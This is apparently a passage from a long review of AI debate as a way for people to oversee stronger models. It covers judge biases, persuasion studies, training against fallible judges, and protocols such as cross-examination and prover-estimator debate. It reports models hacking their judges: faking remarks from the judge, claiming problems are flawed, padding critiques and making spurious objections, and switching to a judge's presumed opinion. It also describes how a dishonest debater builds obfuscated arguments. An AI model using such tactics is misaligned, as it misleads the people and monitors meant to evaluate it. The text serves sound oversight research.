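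In the necklace story, accuracy depended heavily on which evidence judges used. Of the 34 judges whose written explanations relied on physical evidence, 29 correctly named Fiona. Only 4 of the other 16 did. One judge who blamed the colonel wrote that his pockets "provided a better opportunity than the indentations in the carpet". In a story about a missing quarterback, however, judges who cited physical evidence did worse than the rest (63% against 76%), so using a checklist to remind judges to look for it might not help everywhere.

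### Speaking first and speaking last

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates the gap was wider, at 75% against 32%. Liu and colleagues' design can't establish that speaking order caused these gaps, though they treat it as the cause.

The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair, and 51% and 29% in the second. The results would look the same if the first two stories were just easier. The last two stories shared a speaking order and still differed by 22 points, which is as large as the supposed order effect. Researchers would have to run each story in both speaking orders to separate order from difficulty.

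AI judges have shown the opposite preference. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four language models debated moral dilemmas and contested opinions while a weaker model judged. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in all but one pairing of models. The second speaker had seen the first speaker's latest argument and had the last word. In their later study with human judges, the researchers avoided this problem by having both debaters write at the same time.

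*Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* treats it as largely established that the order in which people hear two persuasive opinions matters, but notes that some studies find the first has more influence and others the last. According to *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, legal psychologists have paid particular attention to the influence of evidence presented last. Early impressions can also persist. In an experiment described in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a tentative verdict affected the final verdicts of students playing jurors.

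Developers would therefore have to measure the effect of speaking order with their own judges. If they assign the order at random, the effect helps honest and dishonest debaters equally often. In training it then acts like random error, so honesty has a smaller advantage and debaters learn it more slowly, but the advantage does not reverse.

### Belief bias

A judge's own opinions can matter more than anything about the way a debater argues. The inventors of AI debate feared this in 2018, and belief bias is one of the most studied biases in reasoning. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* illustrates it with two arguments. The first runs:

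1. No addictive things are inexpensive.
2. Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
3. Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

People often accept this argument because its conclusion is true. But the conclusion doesn't follow, since lines 1 and 2 could both be true even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette. The second argument has the same form but swaps "cigarettes" and "addictive things", so it concludes that some cigarettes are not addictive, and people usually reject it.

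Psychologists disagree about how beliefs distort people's judgment of arguments. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell strong arguments from weak ones, from response bias, which is how strong an argument has to seem before they accept it. For decades, researchers thought that beliefs affected sensitivity. According to *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018), a study by Dube and colleagues challenged every existing theory by suggesting that this finding came from an unsuitable statistical model.

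Beliefs can do a lot of damage in a debate even if they change only how strong an objection must seem before the judge accepts it. Suppose a judge has s = 0.9 and b = 0.1, and the apparent strengths of fatal and bogus objections follow bell curves of the same width. If an objection attacks something the judge believes, and the judge raises the threshold by one standard deviation in response, s falls to 0.61 and b to 0.01. The judge is as sensitive as before, but a false claim that suits their beliefs now survives 39% of the time instead of 10%. Someone who knew about the leaning could correct for it by lowering the threshold, but that wouldn't work for a judge who had lost sensitivity.

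The arguments in a debate are usually looser than syllogisms. Deans-Browne and Singmann, in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, measured people's beliefs about eight claims and how they rated arguments of the kind found on social media. Beliefs affected the ratings more than the quality of the arguments did, but people still rated good arguments above inconsistent ones and above appeals to authority. FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one successful replication.

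People may also differ in how they reason. *When fast logic meets slow belief* suggests that belief bias could be an average over two strategies, one based on logic and a more common one based on belief. If different people favour different strategies, changing the judge could change the verdict. That would be more hopeful than a case where nearly every layperson misreads a step.

Debaters can take advantage of a judge's beliefs when they choose their own answers, as the original game allows. In the 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues described the judge to each model as someone likely to disagree with it, then asked which side the model wanted to defend. The models often switched to the judge's presumed side, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

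### Persuasion without an opponent

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans. News outlets covered the finding in July 2026, as in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026). In three of the study's four experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system arguing for it, and rated it again. Compared with a non-political chat, AI systems moved ratings by about 14 points and elite competitive debaters by about 8. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

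The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When held to human length and speed, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than the debaters. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also had little sense of when a partner was misleading them, as the share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

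Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield quoted in Techdirt, calls persuasion by facts "good news for human reasonableness". But false claims persuaded people no less than true ones, which makes the news less encouraging.

The results measure how far one side can move a person's opinion. They don't reveal s or b, because nobody argued back in these conversations and the policy questions had no agreed right answer. A debate's verdict depends on how much more persuasive one side is than the other, and two equally able debaters might leave the judge's opinion roughly unchanged. The AI systems' lead over human experts is therefore weak evidence that debates between AI systems would mislead people. But a judge whose opinion doesn't change gets no closer to the truth. If true and false claims are about equally persuasive when nobody disputes them, the honest debater's advantage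 has to come from the replies, and the judge has to be able to follow those.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies AI models as legal decision-makers, offers a similar explanation for some of its results. A model that can't evaluate arguments can still be swayed by them when it is given only one side. When it is given competing arguments, it has to work out which is stronger, and if it can't, both should seem equally convincing. Having an opponent did help people in Carro and colleagues' experiment, who became more accurate after debate but not after consultancy.

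Those debaters had at most 100 words per turn. Without a limit, an equally able opponent could make the judge's job harder. If two debaters each made 37 claims in 14 minutes, the judge would have to weigh more than five claims a minute and could easily miss a correction.

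## What do AI debaters learn when trained against a fallible judge?

In most of the experiments with people, the debaters were models that had not been trained to win. Training selects for whatever persuades the judge, so it can turn a rare mistake into a common one. Suppose one solution in fifty is wrong but exploits the judge's weaknesses so well that the judge prefers it to any correct solution. If a developer samples 20 solutions and keeps the judge's favourite, the chance of keeping one of these wrong solutions is 33%. With 100 samples, it is 87%. An opponent who exposes the flaw should counteract this effect, and several experiments have tested whether that happens.

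### Searching for the classifier's weak spots

In their 2018 digit experiment, Irving and colleagues used a search program instead of trained debaters. Before revealing each pixel, the program tried 10,000 continuations and checked the judge's response to each. The experiment therefore approximates the result of very thorough training. The judge was a classifier trained on random pixels, and it stayed fixed throughout.

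| Pixels shown | Classifier's accuracy on random pixels | Must the dishonest debater commit to a digit? | Honest debater wins, moving first | Honest debater wins, moving second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | No | 51.0% | 68.4% | 59.7% |
| 4 | 48.2% | Yes | 83.8% | 86.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | No | 67.4% | 81.5% | 74.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Yes | 87.4% | 90.4% | 88.9% |

The classifier was more accurate with pixels chosen through debate than with random pixels in every setting. The lead was narrowest, 51.0% against 48.2%, with four pixels when the honest debater moved first and the dishonest one didn't have to commit to a digit. But the debaters' search also concentrated the classifier's mistakes on digits it wrongly labelled 8 or 9, and studying its errors on random pixels would have given a developer little warning of this.

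The experiment differs greatly from a debate judged by a confused person. The debaters made no arguments that the classifier could misunderstand, and they couldn't lie about a pixel. The experiment tested only how far a dishonest debater could mislead a judge by choosing which facts to show.

### Self-play on hidden stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain from training debaters. Copies of a small language model, Llama 3 8B, debated questions about stories that the judge could not read. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had trained further on human verdicts from two earlier studies of story debates. Before that training, it sided with a consultant, a single model arguing without an opponent, 72% of the time.

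At each turn, the debater wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The program played out the rest of the debate from each, compared the judge's final confidence in that side, and trained the model towards the speech that did better. The training never used the true answers. The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants also learned to persuade the judge more often (50% of the time, up from 36%), but the judge became no more accurate.

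With training, debaters learned to quote nearly twice as many words from the story as before, while consultants learned to quote less and repeat themselves more. The researchers then tested the same models with GPT-4o, which had no special training as a judge. The debaters who had done well with the first judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51, apparently because they had learned to exploit the first judge's quirks.

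Refutation added surprisingly little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right in 77% of debates, and in 75% of cases where it read arguments from two opposing consultants who had never seen each other's. One-round debates, which leave no room for a reply, worked as well as two-round ones. An 8B model may be bad at refuting, but the result means the experiment barely tested the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

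This judge had learned from human verdicts, so it is a better stand-in for a person than most model judges. But it isn't a good stand-in for a confused person, because it was a more capable model than the debaters and its only disadvantage was not having the story.

### Maths problems and a frozen judge

The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues removed the information gap and let the first debater, called the proposer, choose its own answer. It used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which is RLHF with a model in place of the human rater. The proposer, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered competition maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was right, and its verdicts were the training reward. In the debate version, the proposer's model also played a critic, whose reward rose as the proposer's fell.

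Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. A proposer trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by training against the fallible judge.

The two-point gain is small and matters less than what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy levelled off, and the judge's verdicts remained about as closely related to the truth as before. When nobody knows the answers to the questions, developers can't see when accuracy peaks and stop training there, so they need a method that doesn't get worse when training runs too long.

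The proposer without a critic had learned judge hacking. It wrote in an authoritative tone, claimed that problems were flawed, and inserted fake remarks from the judge or an opponent. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained such remarks. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Each reward was the average of eight separate verdicts on the same solution. Averaging reduces random error, but it didn't prevent hacking because all eight verdicts came from the same model with the same weaknesses. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, hacking set in faster, and the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems more readily than the ability to solve them. They suggest that the judge makes similar exploitable errors across problems, whereas mathematical skill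 is more specific.

Some of the delay in hacking may come from slower training rather than from debate itself, because the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak is also too high, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. But when Kenton and colleagues matched earlier versions of each debater against later ones, they saw no clear sign of the cycling between honesty and lying that the inventors of debate had feared.

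### The critic hacks the judge too

These results depended on limiting the critic to 50 to 150 words. In early runs without this limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. They think debate training probably produces judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

Even with the limit, the critic did not become honest. It often found real gaps in a solution, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and resorted to capitals and bold type. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did. Some critics were told to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, while others were told to present the strongest case against them. Both ended up behaving the same way because they earned the same reward for winning.

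The researchers are fairly unconcerned about the critic lying, because after training they keep only the proposer's first answer. A critic that lies is still useful if the proposer's answers improve. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They are more concerned about the word limit, which may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

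Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier maths problems, which also used a weaker model as judge. The proposer also became more accurate in that experiment, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge hacking got worse as training went on.

The two trends are compatible. Suppose the critic has become so aggressive that the judge rejects 95% of wrong solutions and 70% of right ones. A right solution then wins 30% of the time and a wrong one 5%, so being right raises the proposer's chance of winning by 25 percentage points. If half the solutions are right, the judge's verdicts are correct 62.5% of the time. Once training has made 90% of them right, the same judge is correct only 36.5% of the time, because it now sees mostly right solutions and rejects most of those. Its verdicts are then a poor guide to whether a particular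 solution is right, but they still reward the proposer for being right. If the critic gets even better at attacking right solutions, the 25-point gap closes and that incentive disappears.

Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they told the players to mislead. A proposer told to give wrong answers soon stopped following the instruction, because solving the problem won more often, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. A critic told to mislead a weakened judge kept claiming errors that weren't there throughout training, and the judge accepted these claims, but the proposer still improved about as much.

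Letting the proposer answer the critic also helped with the weakened judge. The judge went back to looking at the mathematics, and the proposer became nearly as accurate as it was under the standard judge without a rebuttal. The extra turn did not help the standard judge. But in its rebuttals, the proposer copied the critic's capitals and bold type and added accusations.

It is hard to tell how much of this would happen with a human judge. The standard judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems unaided, slightly more than the proposer could at the start, so the gap in ability was never large. The judge and proposer also had similar designs and training. A person would presumably notice a solution that pretended to be the judge, but might well be swayed by a long and emphatic critique, and there is some hint of this in the detective-story experiment. The judge in these experiments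 most closely resembles the model that debate's inventors proposed to train on human verdicts so that it could judge most debates itself.

Kenton and colleagues expect models to do the judging in practice too, because one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), far more than people could read fast enough to keep up with training. In their plan, people write the rules of the debate and audit the results. A confused person would then do less damage through any single verdict, but might approve rules that reward the wrong thing.

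### When a critic improves the reward

A critic can't help a judge who doesn't check the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution, on programming and logic problems using five pairs of models. Debate raised the judge's score by between 7 and 16 points for three pairs, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. It made no measurable difference for the other two.

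In the two critic–judge pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying solutions, and the judges also largely stopped checking solutions themselves. In the transcripts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, one of these judges worked through the solution in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Instead, it summarised the two sides' claims. The judges in the three successful pairs nearly always kept checking.

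On those three pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. So s rose while b stayed flat, which is what training a proposer requires. A second consultant did not produce the same gain on programming problems, so the gain didn't come only from using more computing power. The critic's opening statement accounted for nearly all of the gain, and later rebuttals rarely changed a verdict.

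Five pairs are too few to establish what determines whether debate helps. The original paper reports that the judge's general ability did not predict it. A later version with added maths problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), reports that debate helps once a weak judge is above a certain level of ability. Either way, the judges who most needed help got none, which is discouraging for confused judges. A person who can't follow a critic's objection may likewise report only that the critic objected.

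Elasky and colleagues labelled solutions but did not train a model on the labels. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment came closer to training by imitating it through selection. For each of 28 problems, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The researchers could then calculate which solutions a proposer would give if it had learned to please the judge. The judge was a weaker model that gave its verdict in a single token. Generating the debates for one problem cost about $500.

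Without a critic, selecting the judge's favourite solutions made the proposer less accurate on programming problems but about 20 points more accurate on visual puzzles. With a critic, selection no longer reduced accuracy on the programming problems. A typical critique worked about as well as the one most damaging to the proposer. If that holds for real training, developers could use a fixed critic and avoid teaching it to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

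Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where a fixed critic did no better than no critic. Their result comes from actual training, so it deserves more weight on this point. In their experiment, the proposer without a critic had found a trick that works on every problem, and selecting among 50 ready-made solutions to one problem can't uncover such a trick. A fixed critic may handle ordinary mistakes but fail against an unfamiliar tactic.

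Arcadia Alignment also noticed that its critics often announced several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, because they had no private space to think. The group suspects that the judge no longer trusted these critics by the time they raised a fatal objection.

### Guarantees that training may not deliver

The theory of debate mostly describes what happens once both debaters play well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether training teaches debaters to play well, using prover-estimator debate. In this version, a prover splits a claim into smaller claims, an estimator assigns each a probability of being true, and the prover picks the one whose probability it rates as most wrong. The debates were about long stories, and larger commercial models checked the final small claims by majority vote.

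Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the claim it was supposed to split. Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory do not necessarily lead to behaviour that training can find. They describe the failure as structural and write that the players settled into strategies that exploit the estimator.

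Their measurements are fair evidence for a weaker conclusion, that small models can't learn this game from a weak signal. The prover hardly changed during training, so it can't have learned to exploit anyone. In the main experiment it had only 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was scheduled for an update every five rounds over at most 100 rounds, or about 20 updates. Larger versions, up to 8 billion parameters, did not learn clearly either. The checkers' verdicts were also noisy, partly because the claims they received were so muddled. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what capable debaters would do to a confused judge.

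A mathematical result from November 2026 gives a better reason to worry about learning. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that debaters don't know the judge's standard in advance. They have to infer it from verdicts, one debate at a time, and never see the true answers.

Suppose debaters can learn a task after at most d wrong answers when every verdict is correct. Lechner and colleagues prove that for some tasks, k wrong verdicts force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. With d = 10 and 100 wrong verdicts, the learner would make on the order of 1,000 mistakes. A learner shown the correct answers instead of verdicts, with errors in 100 of them, could keep its mistakes not far above 100 over a long enough run. A judge who is wrong 1% of the time could therefore leave debaters wrong far more than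 1% of the time, however long they train.

They also show that some tasks are impossible to learn when the debaters compete but can be learned with only a fixed number of mistakes when they cooperate. An opponent who only wants to win has no reason to choose arguments that reveal the judge's standard. But the cooperating debaters in the model already share the aim of finding the right answer, which developers can't take for granted, so this result doesn't make cooperation a practical remedy.

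Both results cover the worst tasks and allow the judge's wrong verdicts to fall wherever they do the most harm. Random errors would usually do less damage. But debaters who find a systematic error can exploit it repeatedly, which is much closer to the case in the proof.

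## Can the rules of a debate keep its judge from being confused?

A debater can exploit a judge's mistakes only if the judge keeps making them. Developers could look for better judges or change the rules so that a judge has fewer chances to make mistakes. A team at OpenAI tried changing the rules, using people as the debaters, and fixed several problems before finding one it could not fix.

### Debating physics puzzles

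*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates they held in the second half of 2019. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One was whether the water level goes down, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and choose, and the researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

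The team had also tried hiding a text from the judge, but chose physics because its concepts are unfamiliar and confusing to laypeople. That makes these experiments a more direct test of a confused judge than most later ones.

At first the debaters wrote freely, up to 350 characters at a time, and online workers judged. The workers rushed, so the team switched to intelligent, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably, so careless judging can't have been the whole problem.

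Dishonest debaters often escaped by being evasive. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the answer would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, then asked a new question. Judges struggled to remember which questions were still unanswered. Dishonest debaters could also break the problem down in a misleading way, so that each statement might be true but together they led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters who spent the debate attacking this breakdown seemed to do worse than those who had set out a framework first.

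The researchers noticed these patterns mostly while debating among themselves, and they give no accuracy figures. But they were looking for ways to break debate, and a few clear failures are enough to show that it can be broken.

### One small claim at a time

To stop debaters from changing the subject, the team introduced a fixed structure:

1. Each debater supports an answer with two to four short claims, in at most 250 characters.
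2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections they face.
4. The debate moves to one challenged objection, and the debaters argue about that alone in the same way.
5. When no challenged objection is left, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge decides the last dispute. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

Small steps should help an easily confused judge because there is less to misread. A judge who reads each step correctly 99% of the time, and errs at random, would get through a 1,000-step argument without a mistake about once in 23,000 attempts. If the debaters halve the argument ten times, the judge has to read only one step and will be right 99% of the time. The judge also doesn't have to weigh two long cases against each other, which is harder than deciding whether one small claim is false.

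The team told judges to assume that one debater never lies. A judge could then accept whatever both sides agreed on and rule against anyone caught in a lie. Real debaters may both be lying, but if honesty beats every kind of dishonesty under this assumption, it is still the best strategy. But Barnes and colleagues worried that such a judge wouldn't reward a debater for lying a little less, so a debater might never learn to be honest.

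The structure protects a judge who loses track of a long argument or can't remember it, but not one who consistently misreads one kind of step, such as the step about functors, because the debate may end on that step.

The researchers also changed the question the judge answers, because it can be unclear whether a statement is true even when the facts are known. France has no king, for example, so people could disagree about whether "The King of France is bald" is false or neither true nor false. Under the revised rules, the judge decides which of two answers is better. This avoids arguments about the meaning of truth but leaves more room for the judge's own opinions.

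A later rule deals with true statements that mislead. In the detective story about the necklace, the colonel did have large pockets, so an honest debater can't deny it. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* therefore adds a question to every round: which answer is better, given everything the two sides have said in that round? The honest debater can choose to argue about that question and explain why the pockets prove nothing, but the judge still has to follow the explanation.

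A debater can exploit a simple rule for winning even when estimating a probability. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whichever estimate turns out closer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead use a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Under a standard logarithmic score, the exaggeration gains 0.02 points 98% of the time and loses 5.3 points the other 2%, an average loss of about 0.09. This removes the reward for overconfidence, provided the judge can tell whether the claim was true.

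### Claims that change their meaning

Dividing an argument into short claims made ambiguity worse because it cut each claim off from its context. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a dishonest debater who says there are five primes up to 10, including two "between 5 and 10". There are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If "between" includes 5, there are two primes in that range, but the total counts 5 twice. If it doesn't, there is only one prime in that range. The debater can choose whichever meaning suits the objection.

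Something similar happened in a debate about an iceberg that contains an air bubble and floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the total displaced by the ice and air together doesn't increase, so nothing spills. If it means both the ice and the air, it doesn't displace more water. Explaining this in 250 characters is hard, and the judge can't just rule against ambiguous statements, because honest debaters make them too.

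The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent, saved at the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument later came under attack, so it can't tailor its answer. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy always gives the same answer, the honest debater attacks whichever part of the argument that answer makes false. If the answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. The judge doesn't see the questioning, so it takes up none of the judge's attention until a debater quotes an answer.

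Nobody can copy a person, so the researchers devised substitutes. One lets a debater who gets an unexpected answer take the debate back to the point where the ambiguous statement first appeared. In another, which the researchers had not tested, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers the same question.

With perfect debaters, cross-examination extends the problems debate can decide from PSPACE to a class called NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are far too long for a judge to read. In practice it helps with words that have a few distinct meanings, but the judge still has to see why two answers conflict. Most people can tell ice from ice with air in it, but "unique" and "unique up to isomorphism" may sound the same to them. The team also worried about training, because the rule rewards a debater for matching its own copies while staying unpredictable to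 its opponent. They suspected the resulting game has no equilibrium.

Simpler rules have narrower effects. Barnes and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time, partly to remove any advantage from speaking first or last. But then nobody can answer objections raised in the final round, so a judge may believe a bogus one. Short statements keep a judge from being overwhelmed by detail, but they encourage ambiguity, which cross-examination then has to clear up. Requiring debaters to commit to an answer in advance helped the honest debater in the digit experiment, because the liar could no longer switch answers, although it doesn't help a judge who misunderstands the argument for that answer.

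### Flaws that nobody can find

The next problem appeared when Barnes was arguing both sides of a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes. She believed that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue for the dishonest side. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where the mistake was.

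All the rules so far assume that an honest debater can point to the flaw in a false argument. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater can. Barnes and Christiano, who described the problem in December 2020, give the conditions for one:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A few flawed steps are enough to make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so long that checking steps at random is unlikely to find a flaw.
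- Neither debater knows where the flaws are.

Another condition is that a debater with a long, sound argument cannot convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. If debaters could do this, the judge could trust sound arguments and distrust the rest.

One of their examples involves a ball attached to a pole, where the dishonest answer is that the ball speeds up. Suppose the ball circles the pole on a string that winds around it and gets shorter. The ball's speed stays the same (ignoring gravity and air resistance), because the string always pulls at right angles to the ball's path and so changes only its direction. The dishonest answer is tempting because skaters spin faster when they pull in their arms.

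The dishonest debater supports the wrong answer with a tree of smaller questions. Answering yes to the two questions at the top is supposed to imply that the ball speeds up, and further questions support each of those answers. Somewhere, an answer is wrong or a conclusion doesn't follow. But at the early branches nobody can tell which half contains the mistake, and there seems to be no easier way to find it than to check every part. The honest debater could only express a little doubt about each part. One reader commented that someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would have the same doubts.

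Such arguments are easy to construct. Take a false claim F and a statement A that has an even chance of being true. The dishonest debater asserts that A is true, and that if A is true then F is true. Exactly one of these assertions is false, but nobody knows which. The debater can split each of them again in a similar way, which gives four assertions, only one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024, and still only one is false. To make this convincing in ordinary language, the debater chooses an A that bears on the question and sounds like something an honest debater would say.

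Now suppose the judge never misreads a step. Alice presents an argument with 1,024 steps, and Bob says it contains a mistake but he can't find it. They check one step together. The step is certain to be correct if the argument is sound, and has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being correct if the argument is obfuscated. A judge who started at even odds and sees a correct step should now think the argument has a 50.02% chance of being sound.

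The judge could adopt a general rule for objections like Bob's. A judge who always dismisses them will accept every obfuscated argument, so s and b are both 0. A judge who always upholds them will reject every long, sound argument, because a dishonest Bob can make the same objection to those, so s and b are both 1. Either way, a debater gains nothing by being honest, because s equals b. If the judge instead looked for the mistake, they would have to check about 922 of the steps to have a 90% chance of finding it, which is nearly as much work as reading the whole argument.

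So even a judge who is never confused can't settle these debates. The problem comes from what the debaters know, so better explanations or more careful reading would not help.

### Could a judge recognise an obfuscated argument?

Some obfuscated arguments look suspicious. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, has any prime factors smaller than itself. An honest debater can show that it does by running a quick test for primes and proving that the test works. A dishonest debater can choose a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and none above it. One of these two claims is false, but finding out which would require learning something about the factors that nobody knows.

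Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate in practice. An honest debater could explain that people can find mistakes in a short proof far more easily than they can factor an enormous number, so failing to find a mistake is good evidence for the proof but poor evidence for the claims about factors. They saw no such difference between the honest and dishonest arguments in the physics puzzles.

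A reader suggested letting the debaters argue about whether an argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but an expert may suspect an argument because they have solved many similar problems, and a judge without that experience can't check the suspicion. The reader also asked whether the team had shown these debates to other experts to see if they could find the flaws. Barnes said the team had not done so systematically.

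The judge can't reject every long argument that depends on all its parts, because honest arguments often look like that too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments for comparison, and less than half of the tree already contained about 30 parts. A judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on the smallest points, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable. If 30 points all have to hold and each has an independent 99% chance of holding, the whole argument has a 74% chance. If each has a 96% chance, the whole argument has only a 29% chance.

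Experts are often right for reasons they can't turn into steps a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough to check at random, or holds despite several mistakes. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument supporting them.

### Letting an opponent be unsure

Prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain it in plain language, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the mathematics. The debate runs as follows:

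1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims that support it.
3. Bob estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true, and how likely they are to be wrong together.
4. Alice picks one smaller claim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

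In each round, the scoring compares Bob's estimate for a claim with what his estimates for its parts imply. Alice gains points in proportion to the difference if it is in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it is in the other direction. In the last round, the person's judgement replaces Bob's estimates for the parts. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if Bob's first estimate favours her answer.

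Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten smaller claims that must all be true. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, Bob has to name the false one, and his guess is wrong 90% of the time. Under the new rules, he can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the tenth time. On average she gains nothing, so hiding a flaw from both Bob and herself doesn't help her.

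The main theorem extends this to any strategy Alice might use. Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth when averaged over many questions. He needs more computing power than she does, and the extra amount grows steeply with the number of smaller claims she makes, though it doesn't depend on how hard they are to check. For ten smaller claims, the formula includes a factor of about a billion, so the guarantee is practical only when Alice divides each claim into just a few parts.

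The rules must also let an honest Alice win. Suppose all ten smaller claims are true, and a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates as before. He says the main claim is certainly false, but he is off by only ten percentage points on each part, so exposing him earns Alice just 0.1 points. If the argument has several levels, Bob can spread his error more thinly at each one. The rules counter this by multiplying the stakes in every round by a fixed number, ρ (rho).

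This works only if the argument is stable, meaning that if each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the main conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. If the conclusion is that most studies find a drug works, and 60 of 90 do, about 15 of those 60 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. In a proof with 60 steps, one wrong step is enough to invalidate the proof, so ρ is 60.

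The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem false. Three researchers who found and corrected the error are now among the paper's authors. Mathematical arguments are rarely stable, so the paper suggests having debaters in mathematics write proofs that a computer can check, and keeping prover-estimator debate for looser evidence.

If Alice knows the right answer but has no stable argument for it, she loses. Buhl and colleagues point out that the debate then returns no answer, which is safe but not very useful if it happens often. When the protocol came out, Barnes similarly objected that developers could always have stayed safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part was accepting the sound ones. She thinks the protocol doesn't solve the original physics examples, but that her honest debaters might have found more stable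 arguments by drawing on independent lines of evidence.

### What the estimator can't correct

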